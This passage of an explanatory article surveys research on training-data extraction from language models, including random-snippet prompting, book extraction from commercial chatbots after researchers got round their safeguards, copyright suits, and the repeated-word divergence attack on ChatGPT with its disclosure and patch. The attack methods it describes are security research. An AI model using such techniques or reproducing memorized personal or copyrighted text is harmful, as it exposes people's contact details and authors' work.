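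Loops also appeared when several branches were equally good. The network tended to assign slightly higher probabilities to the same branches on each visit, so greedy decoding returned to branches that had already failed. Pipis and colleagues later corrected a programming error in these experiments and retrained the networks, which changed some details but not the main conclusions. The error did not affect the tests of existing models.

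The graph also shows how a loop strengthens itself. Pipis and colleagues made one training example in 1,000 an endless loop between the start and the junction. In an ordinary example, one such circuit has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In the looping examples, it is certain. By Bayes' rule, after k circuits the odds that the text comes from a looping example are

(0.001 / 0.999) × (1 / 0.21)^k

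An ideal predictor would put the probability of another return at about 10% after three circuits, 71% after five and 92% after six. In the trained networks, this probability rose similarly towards 1 as the loop continued. In networks trained without the looping examples, it stayed roughly constant. Ordinary training data probably contains some endlessly repeated text, which could affect a language model in the same way as the looping examples.

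A higher temperature reduces looping because the model sometimes samples a different step. It does not correct the learned probabilities, so Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap. In a version of the graph task whose training examples also explored wrong branches, the network's paths at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

Reasoning models can also copy too much of the prompt into their output. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on arithmetic problems with prompts of 64,000 tokens. When less than 40% of the ten-token sequences in its reasoning overlapped with the prompt, accuracy was between 55% and 64%. With more overlap, accuracy fell to 11% and eventually to zero, while the reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. Hard problems may cause both the copying and the wrong answers, so these results do not prove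 that copying is harmful. But extensive copying clearly does not help the way a second copy in the prompt does. The effect of repetition depends on what is repeated, where and how often.

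## Extraction with snippets of ordinary text

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so the simplest way to look for memorized text is to give it a few words and check whether the continuation appears in the training data. Checking the output is harder than writing the prompt, because developers often keep their training data secret and even a public training set may contain trillions of tokens.

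### Random snippets

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with public weights but unpublished training data. According to Nasr and colleagues, Carlini's team prompted the model with short strings from the web, then searched for its outputs on Google by hand. They confirmed about 600 memorized sequences, or roughly 0.00001% of the training data. They considered this a loose lower bound because checking took so long.

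Nasr and colleagues used the same kind of prompt but automated the check. They took random five-token snippets from 100 million bytes of Wikipedia and used each as a separate prompt, until they had a billion tokens of output from each of nine models with public training sets. To search those sets quickly, they built an index that sorts the text from every starting position alphabetically, so a program can find any string much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. They counted an output token as memorized if it was part of a verbatim match of at least 50 tokens with the training set.

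| Model | Parameters | Output tokens in a match | Distinct 50-token strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 6 billion | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 3 billion | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 7 billion | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

The last column counts overlapping strings of 50 tokens, so a single matching passage can be counted many times. A passage of 100 tokens, for example, contains 51 such strings. For Pythia 6.9B, 0.548% of a billion tokens is 5.48 million tokens, which has room for at most about 110,000 strings that don't overlap. The count in the column is more than ten times that.

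Nasr and colleagues also repeated the experiment on GPT-2, comparing the output with nine terabytes of web text because the training data was unavailable. They found matches for 0.135% of the output, or 1.35 million tokens. The 2021 total was therefore small mostly because checking was slow. The new figure is probably also too low, since it leaves out any memorized text that is not in the nine terabytes.

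The share of output that matches training text doesn't measure how much a model has memorized in total, because the model may repeat the same passages. Pythia 1.4B at first produced distinct memorized strings faster than GPT-Neo 6B, but its new ones became rare sooner, and GPT-Neo 6B overtook it as the researchers generated more text.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark N fish, later catch K fish, and count the L marked ones among them, which gives an estimate of NK/L. This assumes that every fish is equally likely to be caught. Some memorized strings come up far more often than others, so the method gives too low a total. Nasr and colleagues instead used the Good–Turing estimator, which in its simplest form is

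P(the next string is new) ≈ (number of strings seen exactly once) / (total number of strings seen, counting repeats)

If 1,000 memorized outputs include 300 strings that appeared only once, the next memorized output has about a 30% chance of being new. The researchers applied a refined version of this estimate repeatedly to simulate much longer runs. From a billion tokens of GPT-Neo 6B's output, they predicted about 3.6 million distinct memorized strings. They found more than 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text, so even the refined estimate was far too low.

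### Random snippets and true openings

Nasr and colleagues also compared prompting with random snippets to the test for discoverable memorization, in which an auditor prompts the model with the true preceding text. They used 16,647 sequences from the training data of GPT-Neo 6B. The model completed 5,010 of them when given their true openings. Of those, 1,799 (36%) also appeared in the output from random Wikipedia snippets. Another 618 sequences appeared only in that output.

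Someone without the training data could therefore obtain more than a third of the text that the auditor's test found. This took several hundred billion tokens of output, and the amount of extracted text was still rising almost in proportion to the output, so generating more would probably have increased the share. The auditor's test missed the 618 extra sequences, so it is not a true upper bound. Nasr and colleagues suspect this is because the test used greedy decoding.

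These counts are useful for comparing the tests but not for estimating how much of its training data the model memorized. The model completed 30% of this sample when given the true openings, while the usual figure for a whole training set is about 1%.

Hayes and colleagues address the problem with greedy decoding by asking how many attempts a passage would take. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts have at least a probability p of producing it once or more. If q is again the probability that a single attempt succeeds, this requires

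n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For the Pythia passage described earlier, with q = 16.2%, four attempts give an even chance of extracting it and 14 give a 90% chance. If q is 0.1%, the same chances require 693 and 2,302 attempts. Researchers can calculate q without making these attempts by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the definition to models that do not have to generate text from left to right.

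Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in Pythia's training data. With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3% of them and Pythia 12B completed 3.07%. With top-k sampling and no limit on attempts, the figures would be 9.04% and 16.07%.

The greedy figure can be too high when a user has only a few attempts. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails that a user has at least an even chance of obtaining doesn't reach the greedy figure of 1.3% until about 17 attempts per email. The choice of method can also change which model appears to have memorized more. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but with sampling GPT-Neo's rate was higher for any number of attempts.

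With enough attempts, a model might also produce text it has never seen. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the test on emails from outside the training data. Requiring only a 10% chance of success, they found almost no matches within 50,000 attempts, and the match rate stayed below 1% even with very large numbers of attempts. The rate for the Enron emails, which were in the training data, was more than 5%, so luck explains few of the matches on training data.

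### Books

A model can memorize one work almost completely even if its average memorization across the training set is low. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization of individual books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that developers used to train several of those models.

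For each book, they took the first 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability q that the model would produce the next 50. They repeated this test every ten characters through the end of the book, which took about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a continuation as extracted if q was at least 0.1%. Reaching that threshold over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 87% per token, which is very unusual for text that a model has not memorized.

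They then calculated

coverage = (characters inside at least one extracted continuation) / (all characters in the book)

The table shows how coverage changes as the minimum value of q increases. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books in training.

| Model | Book | q at least 1% | q at least 10% | q at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
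| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

The share of *Harry Potter* that can be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B is 91% if a passage may take up to 100 attempts on average, but 43% if it may take only two. The difference between books is much larger. Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3, but almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. At the 0.1% threshold, its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%. The researchers picked half of those books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by the authors suing Meta, so we can't infer from these results what share of all books a model has memorized.

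Coverage is a generous measure in one respect, because most characters fall inside roughly 20 overlapping continuations and only one has to succeed for a character to count as covered. Longer prompts uncovered more memorized text, as Carlini and colleagues had also found. But when Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prompts to as many as 800 tokens, the gains shrank and some parts of the books never reached the threshold.

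The researchers also tested Llama models on books published after their training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no continuation came close to the threshold. They ran a similar check with Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. In one Books3 title, it could complete only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. These checks are good evidence that high coverage comes from memorization.

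Coverage still describes pieces of a book, each obtained by supplying the true text before it, so the person extracting them must already have the book. In a further experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*'s opening chapter and obtained a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. They used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several possible continuations and chooses among them later. Researchers can use beam search on a model they run themselves, but the commercial services in the next experiment did not offer it.

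Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) tried to extract books from four commercial chat models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the response roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. The researchers had to circumvent safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

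Over tens of thousands of words, a model usually makes small mistakes, so requiring an exact copy would miss most of the memorized text. Ahmed and colleagues used a program that finds verbatim blocks, joins blocks separated by a few words and discards any result with fewer than 100 matching words. The share recovered is

recall = (matching words in the remaining blocks) / (words in the book)

In the best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, recall was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. These figures aren't a ranking of how much each model memorized, because the runs used different settings. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may understate how much of the book it could reproduce.

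*Harry Potter* was also an unusually favourable case. The researchers tried to extract 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized well, but most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the book. However, they extracted nearly all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including two still under copyright.

The 100-word minimum makes a coincidental match very unlikely. This matters because the companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers had to infer from the output that the data contained the text. But the minimum also excludes some copying. In one passage that Gemini generated from *The Da Vinci Code*, the program discarded every verbatim block it found because each was too short.

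Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results in September 2025. When they checked again three months later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Song lyrics in a German court

Copyright cases have also produced evidence about memorized text. In GEMA v OpenAI, the German music rights society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the prompts to GPT-4 and GPT-4o simply named a song and asked for its lyrics or chorus. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the originals almost word for word, with most of the errors at the beginning or end.

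This is in some ways stronger evidence of memorization than a test with true openings. The prompts contained no lyrics for the model to copy, and both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. But nine popular songs can't show how often ChatGPT reproduces less familiar text, because models memorize repeated text more readily and the lyrics of hits probably appear on many web pages.

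OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns rather than particular texts, and that users are responsible for the output because they write the prompts. BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* adds that OpenAI pointed to the randomness in how the models choose tokens. The company also relied on an exception in European copyright law for text and data mining.

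The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the court treated memorization in a model's parameters as a form of copying, even if the parameters store the lyrics only as probabilities. The court held OpenAI responsible for the output and rejected the data-mining defence, but dismissed the claims based on authors' moral rights.

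A model can memorize text even though, as OpenAI rightly says, it contains probabilities and not a text file, because those probabilities can make one particular continuation almost certain. Courts disagree about whether that legally counts as a copy. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the same Munich court later reached a similar conclusion about the music generator Suno, contradicting a British ruling on an image model.

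OpenAI has appealed against the GEMA decision. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that the company believes the court misunderstood how the models work.

### News articles in a US court

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news publishers have brought related cases. The publishers allege that ChatGPT can recite their articles verbatim. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI give the publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

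OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (September 2026) gives the company's account of the experts' findings. OpenAI's own expert searched the conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction, a rate of 0.00012%. According to the brief, the publishers' experts found rates from 0.000002% to 0.00011%. Applied to 20 million conversations, the lowest rate would amount to less than one conversation, so at least that analysis must have used a different total.

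Before handing over the conversations, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of them, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, to be potentially relevant. OpenAI's expert later found far fewer, 24, although a relevant conversation need not contain a verbatim copy.

These rates describe what ordinary users received, so the 24 cases are evidence of how often copying happens in practice. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 cases. The 24 cases don't show how much of the publishers' text the models memorized, because most users never ask for an old news article and OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse such requests.

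Whether a passage counts as extracted also depends on the length required for a match. The longest verbatim passages the brief mentions are 29 and 43 words. The 29-word passage would probably have fallen short of the usual 50 tokens, and neither would have met the 100-word minimum that Ahmed and colleagues used for books.

OpenAI's expert also tested the models directly with prompts about 710 randomly selected articles and found no reproduction in more than 68,000 outputs. This is good evidence that such prompts rarely work, but the sample is small compared with the number of articles in dispute. If the prompts worked for 0.4% of articles, a random sample of 710 would still have about a 6% chance of missing them all. The case involves 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), and 0.4% of those is about 43,000.

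In another test, the expert used prompts designed to extract text from 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their content. The amount recovered could have varied widely between articles, since the average would be the same if the models had reproduced 44% of one article and nothing from the other 18.

The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, including on models and settings unavailable to ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI says they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those articles, or fewer than 44 words of a 1,000-word article. OpenAI presents these results as evidence that copying is rare even under extreme conditions. However, a small percentage could still represent many articles, since 1% of 10.8 million works is 108,000.

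The publishers dispute whether the 20 million conversations are an adequate sample. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI forced them to accept the sample by misdescribing its records, and that it deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form. The allegations don't show that the missing conversations contained more copying.

The publishers have also cited OpenAI's internal expectations. In 2022, employees expected GPT-4 to memorize a great deal and be surprisingly good at reproducing text verbatim, according to a court filing unsealed in September and reported in Qubit's *Nyilvánosságra került, hogy egy Microsoft-vezető szerint az AI-modellek lopásra épülnek* (2026). Their expectations are consistent with the low rates in ordinary conversations, since a model can memorize text that users rarely request and that it is trained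 not to recite.

Both sides have asked the judge to decide issues in the case without a trial. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes that the publishers' motion covers only training, so a decision on it may not settle how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. Rijo reported on 2 November 2026 that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling.

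## The repeated-word extraction from ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues extracted memorized passages from every base model they tried by prompting it with random snippets of web text, but this method recovered almost none from ChatGPT. They recovered far more by asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. The result shows that a chat model can hold a great deal of training text that normal use doesn't reveal, but it is easy to overstate because the same request has recovered very little from other models.

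The team, led by researchers at Google DeepMind, released the experiment as a preprint in 2023. A revised version with a partly different author list appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Some figures differ between the two versions.

### Ordinary snippets and the chat model

The researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT at the time, through the company's paid developer interface. They asked it to continue five-token snippets and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens that matched text from the web. That is about 10,000 tokens, or at most 200 separate passages. Even OPT 1.3B, a small base model from Meta, had a higher rate, at 0.031%.

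This could mean that gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized very little, or that its chat training and chat format kept memorized text out of its answers. Nasr and colleagues therefore ran the same test on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions but not to hold a conversation. At least 0.85% of its output tokens were part of a match, about 40 times the chat model's rate. OpenAI has not disclosed how the two models are related, but they are presumably similar in size, so the higher rate favours the second explanation.

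In one exchange, the chat model avoided reciting a passage about the BBC that the researchers later found it had memorized. They gave it the opening of the passage, which stopped just before the number of staff, and asked it to continue. The model replied that they had not provided complete information.

### What happened after the repeats

When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it typically printed the word several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text. They call this switch divergence. An output counts as divergent only if the model first repeats the word correctly and then writes something else, so a refusal doesn't count. The text after the switch was often nonsense, but a small part of it was memorized training text.

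In one published run, the unrelated text reads like a blog of book reviews. It includes a long list of a children's author's works that matches a web page word for word, and a review, probably invented, in which the heroine is torn between two men with the same name. One output can therefore contain both memorized and invented text, and a reader couldn't easily tell them apart.

The repeated word raised the share of memorized tokens in the output to roughly 3%, about 150 times the rate for ordinary snippets. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's 2023 summary for general readers, reports a rate above 5% in the strongest configuration.

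The size of the increase depends on the baseline. In a smaller test with 1,000 snippets, Nasr and colleagues measured 0.08% for the chat model instead of 0.02%, which makes the increase about 36-fold. The comparison with the instruct model is less secure. The researchers put ChatGPT's rate under the repeated word at three times the instruct model's rate of 0.85%, but in the smaller test the instruct model reached 2.48%, nearly as high as ChatGPT's 3%. On either baseline, the repeated-word request removed the gap between the two models.

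One repeated word led ChatGPT to print memorized text 164 times as often as another. This ratio is so large partly because the weaker word produced almost nothing, so it isn't typical of the difference between two words. Some words caused divergence less often, and some produced less memorized text even when the model did diverge.

The repeated word sometimes influenced the subject of the text that followed. When the word was connected with literature, the researchers found paragraphs from novels and complete poems, including "The Raven". Sexual words tended to lead to explicit text.

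In the preprint, only single-token words made ChatGPT switch from repeating the word to producing other text. With longer words, it either kept repeating correctly or declined the request. OpenAI's interface did not provide token probabilities for the chat model, so the researchers measured this effect in the instruct model. After about 250 repeats of a single-token word, the probability of another repeat fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats.

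"Never" may be too strong, since *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a dissertation by team member A. Feder Cooper, describes longer sequences as "more variable" in causing divergence. The difference between single-token words and longer ones is large in both accounts.

### How the researchers checked the text

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers needed a substitute to search. They combined four large public collections of training text (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into a corpus of about 9 terabytes. Much of the text in these collections comes from the web, as much of ChatGPT's training data probably does.

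They indexed the corpus the same way as the training sets of the open models. The index took 45 terabytes, too much for one machine's memory, so they split it into 32 parts and loaded them one at a time. Building it and running all the searches for the preprint took three weeks on a single large server.

A match again had to be at least 50 tokens long. Some matches are especially hard to explain by chance because they include a Bitcoin address and web links with long random codes.

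The counts are lower bounds because the corpus can't contain everything OpenAI used and the search ignored copies with even one changed token. The researchers repeated the search on random samples of the corpus to see how much its size mattered. Searching a 200-gigabyte sample found slightly under 20% of the matches. They estimated from the growth in matches with sample size that doubling the full corpus would add about another 20%, and concluded that the corpus was already large enough for nearly tight estimates.

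A manual search suggested that the corpus was missing more memorized text than the 20% estimate implied. The team split 494 outputs that might contain memorized text into 50-token pieces and searched Google for each piece. They found 150 of the outputs online, while the automatic search had found 70 in the corpus. If doubling the corpus added only 20%, it would have raised the 70 to about 84.

Two differences could explain the gap. The estimate assumes additional data would resemble the four collections, but the web contains much that they leave out. The type of data matters, because RefinedWeb yielded fewer matches than The Pile despite being larger (about a terabyte, compared with 400 gigabytes). The hand search also accepted near-verbatim text, so some of the extra 80 outputs may be close copies that the automatic search was designed to reject. The hand count supports the claim that the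 automatic count is too low, but it doesn't show that a larger corpus alone would double the automatic count.

The 404 Media article *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* also traced some of the published passages to CNN, Goodreads, Wikipedia, terms-of-service documents and blogs.

Someone without a large corpus to check against would find it harder to pick out the memorized text. Nasr and colleagues tried a score that compares how predictable a text is under the model with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Memorized text should be easy for the model to predict without being repetitive. They describe the score as highly precise, but the best precision they report is just over 30% when checked by web search and 15% when checked against the corpus. In the full sample of 494 outputs, the shares were 30% and 14%, so the score apparently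 did little better than picking outputs from the sample at random.

### How much text they recovered

The researchers spent $200 on queries. The preprint reports more than 10,000 distinct memorized examples, and the 2025 version reports 27,171, although its introduction still uses the older figure. Both versions report the same budget, so the increase may reflect a different way of counting rather than a larger experiment. At the higher count, each example cost less than one cent.

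The count of distinct examples is best read as the number of different strings the team found, which is larger than the number of different documents. The 100 longest examples, for instance, include four copies of the same text about a silent-film actor, each with slightly different surrounding text.

The longest string had more than 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Several hundred had more than 1,000 characters. The rest included code, the abstract of a *Nature* article, bibliographies, copyright notices and alphabetical lists of countries. Some outputs combined two memorized texts, such as two common software licences.

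Much of the extracted text is boilerplate that appears on many websites, and disclosing it harms nobody. The result matters because of the exceptions, such as personal contact details, and because it is evidence that the model stored so much text word for word.

### Two counts of personal data

The researchers measured personal data differently in the two versions of the paper. For the preprint, they used pattern-matching rules and a language model to search 15,000 outputs for phone numbers, email and physical addresses, social media handles, web addresses, names and birthdays. They then searched the corpus for each item, to exclude details that ChatGPT had invented. By this method, 16.9% of the outputs contained memorized personal data. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8% had at least one item that was also in the corpus.

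The 2025 version reports phone numbers and email addresses only. A pattern-matching program flagged 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs, or 9.5%. The paper describes no check of these against the corpus, so some of the numbers and addresses may be invented. The lower figure therefore covers fewer kinds of data but applies a looser test to them, and the drop from 16.9% to 9.5% is not evidence that the first count was wrong. (The number 16.9% also appears in the 2025 version, where it is the share of ChatGPT's output tokens that were memorized after the researchers fine-tuned the model.)

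Both percentages describe outputs from an unusual request, so neither estimates how often ChatGPT reveals personal data in an ordinary conversation. They also don't count people; in the preprint, 16.9% of 15,000 outputs is about 2,500, yet the researchers report finding identifying information about dozens of individuals. Many outputs must have repeated the same details or contained items that don't identify a private person, such as a company's web address.

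Even so, some of the details were real and sensitive. One output contained the email signature of a company's founder, including a mobile number. A match in the corpus shows only that such details were already online, but their appearance in a chatbot's answer still matters because someone who removes their phone number from a website can't remove it from a model that has memorized it.

### Estimates of the total

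The $200 experiment recovered several megabytes of text. Nasr and colleagues again used the Good–Turing method to estimate how much more the model had memorized. The method uses the number of items seen only once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new.

More than 93% of the memorized strings from ChatGPT had appeared just once, 4% had appeared twice, and almost all of the rest had appeared three to nine times. By the simple form of the estimate, the next memorized string would have had about a 73% to 85% chance of being new, which implies that the search had covered only a small part of the memorized text.

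The researchers simulated a much larger experiment from these frequencies and obtained a lower bound of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences, but advised against relying on it. For GPT-Neo 6B, the method had stabilized only after about 500 million memorized examples, and they had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT. The figure is therefore probably far too low, as with GPT-Neo.

The gigabyte estimate comes from a different, looser calculation. ChatGPT produced new memorized strings faster than any open model in the study, and the rate had hardly begun to slow. Nasr and colleagues assumed that it would eventually slow roughly as GPT-Neo 6B's did, which would put the total at hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, or about a gigabyte.

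These two figures are consistent because the sequences overlap, as in the counts for the open models. A token is about five characters of English, so a gigabyte holds about 200 million tokens. In long passages, that many tokens can contain nearly 200 million sequences. By the same arithmetic, the 1.5 million sequences in the Good–Turing estimate could fit into less than 10 megabytes if they came from long passages, but would need about 375 megabytes if none overlapped.

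Nobody has extracted a gigabyte from ChatGPT. The preprint's abstract refers to extracting "gigabytes" from a list of models that includes ChatGPT, and 404 Media quoted that sentence. If the $200 yielded five megabytes, a gigabyte would have cost $40,000 at the same rate, and more in practice because repeats become more common as the search continues. The curve borrowed for the gigabyte estimate may also be wrong for ChatGPT, whose size and training data are secret. A gigabyte is a plausible guess at how much the model stored, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the several megabytes the team recovered.

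### Why an ordinary audit would miss it

The experiment produced a set of passages that a commercial model was known to have memorized, which outsiders rarely have. The researchers used these passages to check the standard audit, in which the tester gives the model the true beginning of a passage and looks for the correct continuation.

The researchers took the 1,000 longest strings that ChatGPT had printed, gave both the chat model and the instruct model all but the last 50 tokens of each string, and asked for the rest. The chat model completed 3.5% exactly and came close on another 4%. The instruct model completed 75% exactly and came within five words on 84%.

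So an auditor who tested only the chat model would have missed more than 90% of these passages, although that model had already printed every one of them. The instruct model's high score also suggests that the passages both models had memorized came mostly from the earlier training on web text, since the two models probably had different fine-tuning data. Later training seems to have changed when the chat model reproduces the text, but not to have removed the text from the model.

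The 75% is probably higher than the rate for memorized text in general, because the longest strings give the model the most context. The passages had also already emerged in full, so they may be among the best memorized. The chat model had the same advantages, which makes its 3.5% more striking.

The experiment can't separate the effect of chat training from that of the chat format, which may lead the model to respond to the beginning of a passage instead of continuing it. Either effect would cause the audit to miss memorized text.

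In their summary for general readers, the researchers argue that developers should test base models as well as finished products. They acknowledge that a failure in the base model need not carry over to the product. For example, a base model trained on the web can produce hate speech, but alignment exists to prevent that. The case for testing both is stronger for memorization, because the repeated-word prompt showed that a paying user could still extract memorized text from the finished product.

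### Other models

The preprint describes the result as specific to gpt-3.5-turbo and says that it did not carry over to any other production model the team had tested. Coverage of the paper often omitted this restriction, and the title makes it easy to miss by referring to production language models in general.

For the 2025 version, the team gave the repeated-word prompt to 12 open base models. All diverged, but at very different rates. OPT 1.3B diverged in 32.3% of cases and the similarly sized Pythia 1.4B in 85.3%. Divergence rarely led to memorized text, which appeared in less than 0.05% of cases for the two Pythia models and less than 0.14% for LLaMA 65B.

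The tests with ordinary snippets had shown that these models had memorized text, so divergence and memorization are not enough on their own. Gpt-3.5-turbo's divergent text reproduced memorized passages more often, and the experiment doesn't identify why.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a similar result. It diverged in 44% of 3,750 outputs, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs were memorized, and they came from 23 documents. The queries cost $113, or about $5 per document. A memorized example from ChatGPT had cost less than a cent, so the request was hundreds of times less productive on Gemini, even allowing for different prices and ways of counting.

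The repeated-word request did not work on GPT-4, but after the researchers fine-tuned the model, 11.35% of its output tokens were memorized. When one extraction method fails, it therefore doesn't mean that the model has memorized less, because another method may still recover the text.

The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo on the same data many times. Companies have a reason to do this, since a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run, and good web text is limited. In a test on open models, a larger fraction of the training data could be extracted from models trained on it more times. This could explain why so much text could be extracted from ChatGPT, but OpenAI has not published how many times it repeated the data.

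### Disclosure and the patch

Milad Nasr noticed on 11 July 2023, while working on another paper, that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt contained a repeated word. The team did not recognise the importance of this until 31 July, when they compared the outputs with The Pile and found long matches. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited the customary 90 days and published on 28 November. They also sent drafts to the developers of the open models.

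The team said they were surprised that nobody had found the problem earlier, given that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users. According to a footnote in the preprint, several independent researchers had described the odd behaviour in early August 2023 but didn't realise that some of the text came from the training data. They had little reason to suspect this without a corpus to search.

OpenAI had blocked the request in ChatGPT by the time of publication, when 404 Media tried it and was refused. The block may not have covered every way of accessing the model. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported that its writer could still get a result from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. This informal test is weak evidence about how much memorized text remained available there.

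The 2025 version confirms that OpenAI patched this method. In the general summary, the team distinguishes the exploit (the repeated word) from the underlying vulnerability (the model has memorized text and can diverge). A developer can stop the exploit by refusing such requests or filtering them out, but the memorized text stays in the model, where a different prompt might reach it.

### Later tests

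Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, tried the repeated-word request on six open models, with 500 prompts for each. They looked for matches of at least 50 tokens in public training data and discarded repetitive ones. The three chat models, all from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, produced no matches. Of the three base models, only Llama 2 70B produced any, in 0.2% of its outputs.

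Llama 2 70B stopped doing the repetitive task in 78% of its runs but did not print training text. Ordinary Wikipedia snippets worked much better on it, with a match in 8.6% of outputs. ChatGPT showed the reverse pattern. One plausible reason is that a base model already continues ordinary text and has no chat role to abandon.

Finding no matches in 500 runs is consistent with a true match rate of up to about 0.6%, so someone willing to send tens of thousands of prompts might still find memorized text. But a rate that low would make the method a poor way to look for it.

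Google repeated the test on its own newer models with 3,750 prompts of the same kind, as described in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The table lists these results beside the earlier ones. Units vary within the last column because the researchers counted tokens, text or whole outputs.

| Model | Outputs that diverged | Memorized text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 0.35% of tokens in divergent outputs |
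| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | about 69% | about 0.2% of text in divergent outputs |
| Gemini 2.5 family | about 59% | about 0.2% of text in divergent outputs |
| Pythia 1.4B | 85.3% | below 0.05% of cases |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 0.2% of all outputs |

The newer Gemini models diverged more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but less of their divergent text was memorized. If divergent outputs were equally long, the amount of memorized text per prompt fell by only 10% to 23%, and rounding in the 0.2% figure could explain that drop. The memorized text was often boilerplate code or web content. When a model did not diverge, it had often refused to repeat the word or misunderstood the request.

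Google also gave its models the true beginnings of more than 700,000 training documents and checked the next 50 tokens against the originals. By this test, the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models memorized much less than earlier Google models, and a detector found no personal information in the memorized text. Less memorization would help explain why divergence reveals so little. However, if Google ran this test on the chat versions, the ChatGPT result suggests it could have missed a great deal of memorized text. Unlike outside researchers, though, Google can compare outputs with the real training data.

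These later tests include models only up to 2025 and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-4. Several model families still diverged after OpenAI's patch, at rates above 50%, but the divergence rarely exposed memorized text. The tests can't show whether some other request would make a current chat model reveal memorized text, as the repeated word did with gpt-3.5-turbo. The usual tests had also failed to reveal that model's memorized text before the team tried an unusual one.

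## Why repeated tokens and small rewordings shift the output

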